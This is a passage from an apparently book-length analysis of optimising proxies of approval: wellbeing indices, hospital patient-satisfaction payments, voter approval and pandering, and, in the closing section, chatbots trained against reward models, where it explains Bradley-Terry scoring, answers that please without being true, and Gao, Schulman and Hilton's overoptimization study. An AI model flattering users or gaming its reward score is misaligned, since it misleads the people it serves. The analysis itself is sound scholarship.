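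Respondents may want to exaggerate in either direction. OECD's *The WELLBY Well‑being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom* mentions a 2022 British strategy document that estimated that raising the least satisfied quarter of places to the national average would be worth between £57 billion and £92 billion. If the government used such estimates to allocate money, residents of a town would gain by claiming to be miserable. Supporters of the governing party might claim to be delighted. One person's answer makes almost no difference in a national survey, so most people probably wouldn't bother to lie. An organised campaign in a small town would be more effective.

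HM Treasury recommends life satisfaction data partly because respondents are less able to manipulate the result. When officials ask people how much they would pay for a new park, those who want the park can name a huge sum. People who rate their lives in a general survey don't know that an analyst will later compare the answers of those who live near parks with everyone else's. This advantage depends on most respondents never having heard of the WELLBY, and it would shrink if life satisfaction became the declared goal of government.

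Frey and Stutzer's evidence about governments comes mostly from other statistics. Governments have redefined unemployment and rearranged their budgets when the official figures became politically important. Nobody seems to have documented a government falsifying its national life satisfaction score to meet a target, so their argument about that score is still a prediction. It is plausible because the score is easy to manipulate. Frijters and colleagues acknowledge as weaknesses that people can lie and that questionnaire design can affect the answers.

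The economist Angus Deaton measured one such effect in *The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of Americans* (2012). When Gallup's interviewers asked about politics just before asking people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, the average rating was about 0.6 points lower. Gallup did not intend this effect. But if the government of a country with 50 million adults gained 0.6 points by dropping such questions from its survey, it could claim 30 million WELLBYs a year, worth £390 billion at the Treasury's price, without improving anyone's life.

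Lecturers at Kingston University in London tried to inflate a different satisfaction score. In 2008 the BBC obtained a recording of them urging psychology students to give good ratings in a national student survey. They told the students that employers would think less of a degree from a university at the bottom of the table. This fits both parts of Frey and Stutzer's prediction, since the lecturers wanted a better score and the students had a reason to give one. The body that ran university funding removed the department's results from that year's survey. It could do so because the lecturers had been recorded, and a subtler hint might have gone unnoticed.

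Frey and Stutzer would publish the findings of happiness research, let citizens debate them and vote, and use them to improve political institutions rather than to calculate the best policy. A government could still manipulate the index to win those debates, but it would gain less if no budget depended automatically on the result.

### Bhutan's index

Bhutan uses a much broader measure, the Gross National Happiness index, which covers nine domains: psychological wellbeing, health, education, use of time, culture, governance, community, ecology and living standards. These contain 33 indicators, some subjective and some factual, such as years of schooling. *A Short Guide to Gross National Happiness Index* (2012), by Karma Ura, Sabina Alkire and colleagues, explains how the index works.

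Each indicator has a sufficiency threshold. For sleep, the threshold is eight hours a night, and sleeping for ten adds nothing. Each person's answers show what weighted share of the indicators they have enough of. Anyone with at least 66% counts as happy, and the index ignores whatever they still lack. It then subtracts the shortfalls of everyone else:

index = 1 − (share of people not yet happy × average share of the indicators they lack).

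In 2010, 59.1% of people were not yet happy, and on average they lacked 43.4% of the indicators by weight. The index was therefore 1 − (0.591 × 0.434), or about 0.743. By 2022 it had risen to 0.781.

This design answers some objections to relying on a single question. A woman who has grown used to having no schooling would still fall below the education threshold, however satisfied she said she was. Arneson's pill might raise his psychological wellbeing, but losing his friends would lower his score for community. A misleading questionnaire would have less effect on the total. Thresholds also reduce the dispute about scales, because the number of people below a given answer stays the same when we relabel the answers. The World Wellbeing Movement's *UK Wellbeing Report 2025* (2025) applies a threshold to the ordinary life satisfaction question and estimates that about 13% of people in the UK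 aged 16 and over answer 5 or below.

The weights are harder to defend. The nine domains count equally, which is itself a judgment about how much each one matters. Life satisfaction makes up a third of psychological wellbeing, so it has a weight of 1/27, or 3.7%. Sleep makes up half of the time-use domain, so it has a weight of 1/18, or 5.6%. Enough sleep therefore counts one and a half times as much as enough satisfaction with life. If psychological wellbeing counted double, life satisfaction would count more than sleep, and the government could not learn from any survey of sleep or satisfaction which weighting was right.

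Thresholds can also distort a government's priorities. Suppose one person lacks 60% of the indicators and another lacks 35%. If the first starts sleeping enough, her shortfall drops by 5.6 points. If the second does, he lacks only 29.4%, so he counts as happy and his entire 35-point shortfall drops out of the total. A government trying to raise the index would gain over six times as much by helping him, though she is much worse off. It could also raise the index by changing the sleep threshold to seven hours. These predictions follow from the formula and aren't evidence that Bhutan has done either.

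The choice of indicators also reflects a view of the good life. A fifth of the culture domain depends on *driglam namzha*, Bhutan's traditional code of etiquette and dress. Around 1990, after the government had made the code compulsory in public life, roughly 100,000 Nepali-speaking people fled Bhutan or left under pressure from the authorities. The government wasn't trying to raise a score, since the index was created long afterward. But the index counts only people who live in Bhutan, and it gives credit for a custom that some of those who left had resisted.

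Governments can avoid fixed weights by publishing the indicators separately. Britain's Office for National Statistics does this for ten areas of life, with facts such as crime rates alongside people's own reports of loneliness. There is then no single national score to raise, but an official choosing between a course and a park must still decide how to weigh a fall in crime against a fall in loneliness. She could publish the result under several reasonable weightings. If the park scored higher under some and the course under others, the council's residents would at least know that they were disagreeing about the weights.

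## Patient satisfaction as a target for hospitals

Frey and Stutzer could only predict what would happen if a satisfaction score decided budgets. American hospitals provide some evidence, because part of their income has depended on patients' ratings since October 2012. Critics feared that this encouraged doctors to prescribe opioids, and a widely cited study found that the most satisfied patients were the most likely to die.

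### How a rating becomes income

The money comes from Medicare, the federal health insurance for Americans aged 65 or over and some younger people with disabilities. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare. Hospitals used to survey patients in whatever way they liked, and CMS's *HCAHPS Fact Sheet* (2022) explains that there was no common standard for comparing the results. In 2002 CMS began to develop a national survey called HCAHPS (pronounced "H-caps"). Hospitals started using it in 2006, CMS published the first results in 2008, and the Affordable Care Act of 2010 made the results part of a new payment formula.

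The HCAHPS survey goes to a random sample of adult patients, whether or not they are on Medicare, between two days and six weeks after they leave hospital. According to CMS's *HCAHPS Fact Sheet* (2024), the current version has 32 questions. Although people usually call it a satisfaction survey, most of the questions about care ask whether or how often something happened, such as how often nurses listened carefully. Only two ask for a general verdict: a rating of the hospital from 0 to 10, and whether the patient would recommend it.

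CMS holds back a percentage of each participating hospital's basic payments for inpatient care and redistributes the money according to a performance score. The federal regulation, eCFR's *Adjustments to the Base Operating DRG Payment Amounts* (2012), set the percentage at 1% in the first year, rising to 2% from fiscal year 2017. In fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the scheme will redistribute about $1.9 billion among 2,448 hospitals, according to Health Policy Alternatives' *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026).

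Patients' answers make up a quarter of the performance score. The rest depends on deaths and complications, safety (mostly infections), and how much each patient costs Medicare. CMS's *HCAHPS and Hospital VBP* (2024) lists the six parts of the survey that count now: communication with nurses, communication with doctors, communication about medicines, information at discharge, cleanliness and quiet, and the overall rating. Nine parts will count in fiscal year 2030.

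For each part, CMS counts only the share of patients who gave the most positive answer. It compares this share with the national median from an earlier year and with the hospital's own earlier result, and uses whichever comparison earns more points. A hospital gains nothing if a patient who would have said that nurses "never" listened says "usually" instead. As with the thresholds in Bhutan's index, the hospital has less to gain from improving care for the patients it treated worst than for those already close to giving the top answer.

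### Satisfied patients who died sooner

Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Satisfaction*, studied 51,946 American adults who took part in a national survey of medical spending between 2000 and 2007 and had seen a doctor at least once in the past year. Participants reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and rated all their health care from 0 to 10. The researchers averaged the five answers, divided participants into four groups by score, and examined their use of health care in the following year. They also checked death records for 36,428 participants over an average of 3.9 years.

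The table compares the most satisfied group with the least satisfied, after adjustments for age, income, insurance, smoking, health, earlier use of care and other differences.

| Outcome | Most satisfied group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any emergency department visit | Odds 8% lower | 16% lower to no difference |
| Any hospital admission | Odds 12% higher | 2% to 23% higher |
| Total spending | 8.8% higher | 1.6% to 16.6% higher |
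| Spending on prescription drugs | 9.1% higher | 2.3% to 16.4% higher |
| Death | Risk 26% higher | 5% to 53% higher |

About 38 in every 1,000 people died during the study. If the least satisfied group died at that rate, a 26% higher risk would mean about 48 deaths per 1,000 in the most satisfied group.

Fenton and colleagues suggested that unnecessary treatment might explain the difference. Patients often ask for tests and drugs that would do them little good, and doctors often agree, which makes the patients happier. But every treatment carries some risk. The most satisfied patients went to emergency departments less and were admitted to hospital more, so their admissions may have been less urgent.

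This explanation probably doesn't account for all the extra deaths. The physician Brenda Sirovich, quoted in the forum post *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, was troubled that the percentage increase in deaths was so much larger than the increase in hospital admissions. A rough calculation supports her. If 11.2% of the least satisfied patients were admitted in a year, 12% higher odds would mean about 12.4% of the most satisfied were, or 12 more people per 1,000. Over 3.9 years, that comes to fewer than 50 extra people in hospital per 1,000, compared with about 10 extra deaths. If the extra admissions caused all these deaths, roughly one in five would have been fatal, which is far too many for treatment that people didn't urgently need. Extra drugs could have caused some of the deaths, but probably not most of them.

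Another possibility is that seriously ill patients depend more on their doctors and rate them more highly. Fenton and colleagues answered that the most satisfied patients reported better health than the others, and that the difference in mortality grew to 44% when they excluded people who had poor health and at least three chronic diseases. But researchers can only adjust for what a survey records, and this survey's list of eight chronic diseases did not include cancer.

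Suppose satisfaction has no effect on survival, but doctors spend more time with patients whose test results worry the doctor, so these patients make up 15% of the most satisfied group and 10% of the least satisfied. If 20% of them die within four years, and only 2% of everyone else, there will be 47 deaths per 1,000 in the most satisfied group and 38 in the least satisfied. The first rate is 24% higher, a difference almost as large as the one in the study. The study's adjustments for health and spending would have removed some of an imbalance like this, but perhaps not all of it. *Satisfied to Death* (Friedberg, Safran and Schneider, 2012) also gives methodological reasons why the result might be spurious.

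Even if satisfaction did shorten lives, the study would not show what happens when hospitals pursue it. Its participants were satisfied or dissatisfied for many reasons. A hospital that wants better ratings could hire more nurses, teach its doctors to explain things or hand out more painkillers, and these would have very different effects on patients' health. Fenton and colleagues cite more relevant research, which found that doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for new back pain, where they are seldom useful. That is some evidence that the incentive changes care, although doctors who accept such contracts may also differ from others in other ways.

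### Hospitals with better ratings

Studies of hospitals mostly find the opposite. Seth Glickman and colleagues (2010) examined the records of 6,467 heart attack patients and satisfaction surveys from 3,562 heart patients at the same 25 American hospitals. Hospitals with higher satisfaction did better on 13 of 14 measures of whether doctors had followed treatment guidelines. Their patients were also less likely to die in hospital, even after the researchers accounted for how well each hospital followed the guidelines. Ranking a quarter of the way higher on satisfaction was associated with the same improvement in the odds of survival as ranking a quarter of the way higher on following guidelines. Satisfaction with nursing had the most influence on the overall rating.

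*Relationship between patient satisfaction with inpatient care and hospital readmission* (2011), by William Boulding and colleagues, found that hospitals with more satisfied patients had fewer heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia patients return within 30 days, after adjusting for the quality of clinical care. The evidence on spending also conflicts with Fenton's. According to *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*, Thomas Tsai and colleagues found that Medicare spent $2,698 less per patient on major surgery at hospitals with higher ratings, mainly because of lower costs after discharge.

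These findings and Fenton's could both be true. When researchers compare individuals, differences in satisfaction come partly from temperament and from whether doctors agreed to requests. When they compare hospitals, differences in temperament largely average out, so differences in nursing and organisation matter more. A hospital with enough nurses will probably have more satisfied patients, and its staff will probably notice sooner when a patient is getting worse.

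But hospital studies have not shown that satisfaction saves lives, either. Good management could produce both high ratings and low mortality, and 25 hospitals is a small sample. *Mortality among Patients with Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Meterko, Wright and colleagues, 2010) avoided part of this problem by studying individual patients' reports. Those who felt their care had been centred on them after a heart attack did slightly better, even after allowing for the treatment they received. These patients may have been responding to good care that the researchers couldn't measure.

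Glickman's and Boulding's data also came from before 2012, when Medicare began tying hospital payments to patient ratings. By Goodhart's law, ratings may have become worse evidence of clinical quality once hospitals had a financial reason to raise them.

### The pain questions

Critics' most serious accusation was that three questions about pain rewarded hospitals whose doctors prescribed opioids freely. Patients said whether they had needed medicine for pain, how often their pain was well controlled, and how often staff had done everything they could to help with it. Pain News Network's *Medicare Pain Questions Being Dropped in 2017* points out that none of the questions mentioned opioids.

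The accusation is true only if doctors felt pressure to raise the score, could raise it by prescribing opioids, and prescribed more of them for that reason. There is considerable evidence that doctors felt pressure. In 2016 the US health department said that many clinicians reported feeling it, though it also said that the pain management questions had "a very limited connection" to payment, according to *CMS proposes eliminating pain management from HCAHPS payment score* in Becker's Hospital Review.

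The financial incentive for hospitals to improve their pain scores was limited. Pain was one of eight equally weighted parts of the patient survey and was worth up to 10 of the survey's 100 points, leaving aside a small bonus for consistency. The survey counted for a quarter of the total score, so pain was worth up to 2.5 points out of 100. For a hospital with $100 million in basic payments, in a year when a total score of 40 was enough to earn back the 2% that Medicare had withheld, each point was worth $50,000. Going from no points for pain to the maximum would have brought in $125,000, or about an eighth of 1% of those payments. Individual doctors could still face strong pressure if managers ranked them by their ratings or based bonuses on those ratings.

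The evidence that opioids raise ratings is mixed. Anthony Jerant, Fenton and colleagues (2018) studied more than a thousand visits to family doctors in California. Patients whose doctors refused a request for pain medication rated those doctors roughly ten percentile points lower than patients whose requests were granted. Brian Sites and colleagues (2018) found that people with conditions such as arthritis and back pain were more likely to be highly satisfied with their care if they took prescription opioids. But Jay Lee and colleagues (2017) found that Michigan hospitals that prescribed more opioids after surgery did not have better scores on the HCAHPS pain questions. The first two studies covered individual patients outside hospital, so only the Michigan study used the measure that Medicare tied to payments.

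There is even less evidence that the payments increased prescribing. In 2016 CMS said that there was "no empirical evidence of this effect", according to Pain News Network's *Medicare Drops Pain Questions in Patient Survey*. National trends don't suggest a large effect. Opioid prescriptions per person peaked in 2012, the year the payments began, and then fell, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Doctors and regulators were becoming more cautious at the time, so prescriptions might have fallen faster without the payments. The publication of pain scores, which began in 2008, might also have affected doctors before the payments started.

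It isn't clear that the payments raised ratings much. Irene Papanicolas and colleagues (2017) found that patients' experience of hospitals improved modestly between 2008 and 2014, but found no evidence that the payments were responsible. If hospitals hardly changed how they treated patients in response, the payments can't have distorted care much. Managers at a few hospitals could still have put heavy pressure on doctors without noticeably changing the average.

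### Removing the target, then the questions

CMS removed the pain questions from the payment formula starting in fiscal year 2018, without waiting for better evidence. The American Hospital Association (2016) had asked it to do this for the time being, while still asking patients the questions and publishing the results. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *CMS Removes Pain Management Questions from HCAHPS Survey* (2016) quotes CMS's aim of eliminating "any financial pressure clinicians may feel to overprescribe". The change was a reasonable precaution, since opioid addiction can be fatal and the pain score had only a small effect on payment.

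From 2018, CMS instead asked patients who had been in pain how often staff talked with them about how much pain they had and how to treat it, as U.S. Pain Foundation's *Despite opposition, CMS to replace pain questions on major survey* describes. This reduced the incentive to overprescribe, because a doctor could earn the best answer without prescribing anything. But the survey no longer measured whether the treatment worked, so a hospital could also earn the best answer if its nurses asked about the pain every hour and did nothing to relieve it.

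Later in 2018, CMS proposed to drop these questions too, and referred to a presidential commission's report on the opioid crisis (The Beryl Institute, 2023). CMS was still asking researchers for any evidence that such surveys influence prescribing, according to Awesome Capital's *CMS plans to cut pain management* (2018). That October, Congress passed the SUPPORT Act, which restricted pain questions that did not also consider whether patients had heard about the risks of opioids and about other treatments. CMS removed the questions to comply (table of changes, OMB.report), and the current survey has no measure of pain.

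Removing the questions loses useful information, because patients can best say whether they were in pain. If the models of proxy failure are right, an optimiser will neglect whatever its measure omits. A hospital that cares only about its score now has less reason to relieve pain than it had in 2012, although an untreated patient may still give it a poor overall rating. Keeping the original questions in the published survey, but out of the payment formula, would have preserved the information without tying payment directly to the answers. Hospitals would still have felt some pressure to score well, since they also compete for patients and care about their reputations.

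### What patients know

In a hypothetical case, two women have the same hip operation and recover equally well. The surgeon explains the operation to one and asks what she is worried about, but talks to his students about the other as if she weren't in the room. Their clinical records would show no difference, but the second woman received worse care. Respect may sometimes improve recovery, for instance because patients who understand their medicines are more likely to take them correctly, but it would matter even if it had no effect on recovery.

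Some of the survey's questions differ from the pain score as critics saw it, because being listened to is part of good care and a patient's report is fairly direct evidence that it happened. The results suggest that hospitals have room to improve. CMS's *HCAHPS Survey Individual Question Top-Box Scores* (2025) shows that in 2024 only 47% of patients gave the most positive answer when asked whether staff had taken their preferences into account when planning their care after discharge.

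Hospitals can also raise these ratings without treating patients better. They could train nurses to say "I want to make sure I'm listening carefully" shortly before discharge, so that patients remember the phrase when they see it in the survey. Respectful care can also be unpleasant for patients. Fenton and colleagues point out that doctors may have to raise upsetting subjects, such as a patient's drug use or the risks of a test the patient has asked for. Patients can stay satisfied even when a doctor refuses a request if the doctor explains the refusal well, but many doctors don't have time to do so.

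Patients are much less able to judge the technical side of medicine than how well staff communicate. Someone can tell whether she understood her surgeon's explanation, but usually not whether it was correct or whether she needed the operation. The survey also can't include anyone who died in hospital, so the worst outcomes don't affect the ratings.

Other measures have to cover what patients can't report. In Medicare's payment formula, excellent patient ratings can partly make up for a poor safety record, because CMS adds the scores together. CMS's public star ratings limit this. TechTarget's *385 hospitals get top marks in CMS' 2026 Hospital Star Ratings drop* (2026) reports that hospitals in the lowest quarter for safety can no longer receive five stars, however well they do on everything else. From 2027, they will lose a star unless they have only one.

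## Voters' approval as a target for governments

Voters have much the same difficulty judging a government as patients have judging a hospital. They know whether a flood ruined their house and whether a cheque arrived afterward, but usually not whether a better levee would have kept the water out. Their opinion also has larger consequences than a patient's, because voters decide whether the people in charge keep their jobs.

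Since the 1930s, Gallup has asked Americans whether they approve of how their president is doing the job. Popular governments are more likely to win elections, so a government that wants to stay in office has a reason to raise its approval rating. This applies to idealists too, because they can't carry out their plans if they lose. Approval doesn't fully determine who wins, since someone can disapprove of the government and still prefer it to the opposition, and election results also depend on the voting rule.

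### Doing the popular thing

To pander is to choose a policy because it is popular, despite knowing that another would be better for the public. In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), Maskin and Tirole worked out when an official will do this.

In their model, an official serves one term, faces an election and may serve a second. In each term she chooses between two policies, one of which is better for the voters. She knows which one, but the voters know only that the popular policy is more likely to be better. Most officials want what the voters would want if they were fully informed, but some want the opposite, and voters can't tell the two kinds apart. Suppose the popular policy is better 60% of the time, and 70% of officials share the voters' aims.

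If every official followed her own judgement, 42% would share the voters' aims and choose the popular policy (0.7 × 0.6), and 12% would choose it because they had the opposite aims (0.3 × 0.4). An official who chose the popular policy would therefore have a 78% chance of sharing the voters' aims, compared with 61% for one who chose the unpopular policy. A newcomer has a 70% chance, so it is sensible for voters who haven't yet seen any results to keep an official who chose the popular policy and replace one who didn't.

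Now take an official who shares the voters' aims and knows that the unpopular policy is better. Doing what she believes in is worth 1 to her, and a second term is worth 2. There is a 10% chance that voters will learn which policy was better before the election, in which case they will re-elect her only if she chose it. If she chooses the better policy, she can expect 1 + (2 × 0.1), or 1.2. If she chooses the popular one, she can expect 2 × 0.9, or 1.8. So she panders, although she wants the same things as the voters and they are behaving reasonably. In general, she will pander if

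value of a second term × (1 − 2 × chance that voters learn in time) is greater than 1.

If a second term is worth 2, she panders when the chance is below 25%. That chance is likely to be low if the election is near or the policy takes years to work. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011) sums up research on the same incentive by Brandice Canes-Wrone, Kenneth Shotts and others as "When in doubt, do the popular thing."

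If the chance is 80%, her desire for office has the opposite effect. Even an official who preferred the worse policy, when it was also the popular one, would expect 1 + (2 × 0.2), or 1.4, from choosing it. She would expect 2 × 0.8, or 1.6, from the better policy, so she would choose that one to keep her job.

Maskin and Tirole's formulas give the following results for these invented numbers.

| Who decides | Expected number of better choices out of two |
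|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | 1.20 |
| Elected official who panders in her first term | 1.30 |
| Official whom voters can't remove | 1.40 |
| Elected official who follows her own judgement | 1.44 |
| Elected official whose results voters will probably see in time | 1.70 |

Pandering wastes the official's knowledge and gives her little reason to acquire any. If finding out which policy is better takes money or effort, an official who intends to do the popular thing would rather pay for an opinion poll than an engineer's report. Maskin and Tirole conclude that judges or appointed experts may be best placed to make technical decisions whose results appear slowly. In *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics*, they apply a similar analysis to public spending. Officials spend on particular groups to show that they share those groups' concerns, and this widens the deficit if voters can't see how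 the spending affects it.

Some evidence about American presidents fits these models. Canes-Wrone and Shotts found that presidents follow public opinion most closely when re-election is near. According to Newswise, they also found that presidents with approval ratings well above or below average were the most likely to take unpopular positions. A president who is far ahead can lose some support and still win, and one who is far behind has little to lose. But following public opinion is pandering only if the president has good reason to think the public is wrong, which is hard for researchers to establish. Disaster policy is unusual because researchers can at least estimate which spending does more good.

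### Paying for the cure

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared two kinds of federal spending in the United States. Relief spending helps people after a disaster, for example by compensating farmers for lost crops. Preparedness spending pays for measures taken beforehand to reduce damage, such as flood control. For each county, the study combined records of both kinds of spending with disaster damage and the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It adjusted for lasting differences between counties, national swings between elections, and how well the president's party had done in each county in the previous election.

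Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. An increase from $1 to $10 per person in a county went with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Voters rewarded payments to individuals, but showed no sign of rewarding relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

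Yet preparedness seemed to be an excellent investment. Counties where the government had spent more on it suffered less damage later, and Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The long-run estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly $3 to $27, and because governments probably fund the most urgent projects first, the next dollar might achieve less than the average one. But even $3 is a good return. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief, almost 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

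This was not an experiment, so the votes may not have been a response to the money. Counties that had supported the president's party received more relief, and the White House may also have favoured places where the party was already gaining ground. But other research supports the finding about relief. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller (2011) estimated that the German government's generous aid after the Elbe flooded in 2002 raised the governing party's vote by about seven percentage points in the affected areas. About a quarter of that gain lasted until the next election.

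The finding about preparedness is more controversial. Healy and Malhotra wrote that voters "seem interested only in the cure". Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that election results don't reveal what voters want, so they asked voters directly. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to prioritize prevention over relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. In a second survey in 2023, when people were thinking less about Covid-19, respondents again clearly preferred prevention.

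Participants also rated imaginary governors who had either increased spending, by raising taxes and cutting other programmes, or declined to do so. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

People can easily support a tax rise in a survey, since they won't have to pay it. Gilens and colleagues therefore looked at real votes as well. Voters approved nine of the 11 general-election referendums on disaster prevention that state legislatures had put to them since 1990 (82%), compared with 75% of such referendums on all subjects. The sample is small, and some of the votes came soon after a disaster, but the result suggests that voters will pay for prevention when asked.

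These results may be compatible with the earlier ones. The researchers told the survey participants what the governor had done, and a referendum names the project on the ballot paper. In an ordinary election, few voters know that a levee was strengthened two years ago, and if it works, nothing happens to draw their attention to it. Healy and Malhotra found no reward for especially large projects either, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but they had no data on news coverage of those projects. They also describe Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s that involved local businesses and community leaders in preparing for disasters. Relative to the previous election, the president's party did 1.9 points better in the participating counties than elsewhere. They consider this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways.

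Politicians may also misjudge what earns approval. Gilens and colleagues cite research finding that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says officials should feel emboldened to invest in prevention. If lack of publicity is the problem, officials would also have to make sure voters hear about these investments.

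### Sharks and bad weather

Voters may also reward or punish governments for events that no policy could have changed. In July 1916, sharks killed four people in New Jersey, and the state's beach resorts lost business. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels described the case in a 2004 working paper and later in *Democracy for Realists* (2016). They estimated that the attacks reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote in the beach counties by about three percentage points when he ran for re-election in November 1916. Since the federal government could do nothing about sharks, they took this as evidence that voters blindly punish whoever is in office when life goes badly.

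Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall re-examined the claim in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018). They collected data on every recorded fatal shark attack in the United States and county-level presidential election results from 1872 to 2012, and found little evidence that attacks hurt the president's party. The New Jersey effect became smaller and less certain when they analysed the data in other reasonable ways. They also applied Achen and Bartels's method to elections in states where no attacks had occurred, and found differences between coastal and inland counties often enough that the 1916 result could easily have been chance. Neighbouring beach counties tend to resemble each other, so they may swing together for reasons unrelated to sharks.

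Achen and Bartels replied that the 1916 attacks caused an exceptional panic and real economic losses, so one shouldn't expect the same effect from an isolated death elsewhere. This is a fair response to the nationwide comparison, but it doesn't explain why similar differences appear where there were no attacks. The shark example now looks like weak evidence about voters.

Their broader argument also relies on droughts and floods, for which the evidence is mixed. Healy and Malhotra found that disaster damage had no significant effect on votes once they accounted for spending. John Gasper and Andrew Reeves (2011) found that voters punished presidents for severe weather but rewarded those who responded by declaring a disaster. Voters who do this are judging the government's response as well as the weather.

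When a government tries to maximise approval, voters do less harm by blaming it for bad luck than by ignoring how well it prepares for disasters. If every president lost three points because of shark attacks, some good presidents would lose close elections, but none could gain votes by governing worse. When voters reward relief and overlook prevention, a president can gain votes by moving money from levees to compensation cheques.

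### What happens when rulers don't need approval

The case for making rulers depend on voters' approval is strongest in places where rulers have not depended on it. In 1943, under British rule, a famine in Bengal killed between two and three million people. Amartya Sen later observed that India had no famine on that scale after it became independent and democratic, although its harvests sometimes failed badly. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he argued that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy.

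Sen gives two reasons why democracy helps prevent famine. Rulers don't starve in a famine, but they can lose an election because of one, which gives them a motive to prevent it. A free press and an opposition also tell them early that people are going hungry. China's government had neither the motive nor the information between 1958 and 1961, when a famine killed perhaps 30 million people. Local officials seeking their superiors' approval reported enormous harvests, and the leadership kept its disastrous farming policies for years.

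Preventing famine is usually cheap for a government that tries. A famine rarely affects more than a small part of the population, and those people mostly starve because they can't afford food. After a severe drought in the Indian state of Maharashtra in 1973, public works created about five million temporary jobs, which gave people wages to buy food.

Critics point to deaths from hunger in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, when both countries had elected governments. Whether these cases refute Sen depends on what counts as a famine and as a functioning democracy, and defining either too narrowly could exclude real exceptions. A safer claim is that democracy makes famine much less likely. Wealth can't fully explain this, because India was very poor for decades after independence.

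Sen also acknowledges that elections did much less to reduce ordinary malnutrition. He and Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that, because India's normal death rate was higher than China's, as many extra people died in India every eight years or so as had died in China's entire famine. Maskin and Tirole's model helps explain the difference. Voters soon see a famine and can easily blame the government for it, but a child's death after years of poor nutrition rarely makes the news. Consistent with this, research by Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess, which Healy and Malhotra mention, found that Indian politicians responded more vigorously to crises in places with a more active press.

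### A check or a goal

Sen's argument supports using approval as a check on power. Karl Popper thought the great advantage of democracy was that people could get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. To do that, voters have to notice when a government is failing them badly, but they don't have to know whether the next million should go to levees or to crop insurance. They would need to know much more if approval were the goal, because the government would use it to choose between all its policies, including those whose effects voters can't see.

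If approval makes a policy good, an official who strengthens a levee without anyone noticing and then loses office has governed badly. Someone who sees approval only as a check on officials can say that the voters had the right to remove her and that she was still right about the levee. Maskin and Tirole draw a similar distinction when they value elections for disciplining officials whose aims differ from the public's, but add that "simply carrying out what the public wants can be counterproductive".

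Approval ratings also don't restrain a government if people can't act on their disapproval. In 2015, Timothy Frye and colleagues tested whether Russians were lying to pollsters about Vladimir Putin. They showed people lists of politicians and asked only how many they supported, so nobody had to reveal an opinion of Putin. Comparing lists with and without his name, they estimated his support at about 80%, within ten points of what people said when asked directly, so much of the approval seems to have been sincere. But the government controlled the main television channels and kept serious rivals out of elections, so it could influence what people approved of and had little to fear if they changed their minds.

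Even honest and well-informed approval can be a bad guide to policy when a minority bears the costs. Suppose the majority's preferred policies produce a net benefit of 10 in seven cases out of ten, but harm a minority so badly in the other three that each produces a net loss of 30. Always following the majority then loses an average of 2 per decision, which is worse than never following it. Maskin and Tirole show that an elected official who weighs everyone's interests will still side with the majority if she wants to keep her job badly enough. They see this as a reason to let unelected judges decide cases that threaten a minority's constitutional rights.

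Officials whom voters can dismiss have a reason to please them, so it is difficult to use approval as a check on officials without also making it their goal. A society can weaken the incentive to pander by helping voters learn the results of policies sooner. Maskin and Tirole suggest independent bodies that evaluate elected officials' performance, such as the auditors who report to the US Congress. The auditors shouldn't have to win elections, or they might pander too. But removing officials from voters' control is also risky. In the example above, three in ten officials want the opposite of what is good for the public, and voters couldn't remove one who became a judge for life.

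## Language models trained on users' approval

The effects of pursuing approval are easier to study in chatbots such as ChatGPT than in governments or hospitals. Governments and hospitals pursue approval alongside other aims, and nobody can rerun an election to see the effect of slightly more pandering. Part of training a chatbot is adjusting a program until it scores well on a prediction of people's approval, and researchers can measure what else changes as the score rises.

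### From comparisons to a score

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes three standard stages of training. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then on examples of instructions with good responses. In the third stage, preference training, they use people's judgements of which responses are better.

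In a common version of this stage, people see two answers to the same question and choose one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the scores are fitted to the choices with a formula by the statisticians Bradley and Terry:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

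If 73% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the reward model should score A about 1 point higher, and if 88% do, about 2 points higher. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person has to read these answers, so developers can repeat the process far more often than they could with human judges.

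People's choices between answers show which one they preferred, but not why. Suppose a man asks whether he was wrong to miss his sister's wedding for a golf tournament. One answer explains how she probably felt, and the other tells him that he deserves time for himself. If 73% of judges choose the second, it scores one point higher than the first, whether they found it true or just pleasant.

The score can therefore mislead if the reward model wrongly predicts what people approve of, or if people approve of a bad answer.

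### A score that outran its judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the first problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimised answers for a small model's score and checked how the gold score changed.

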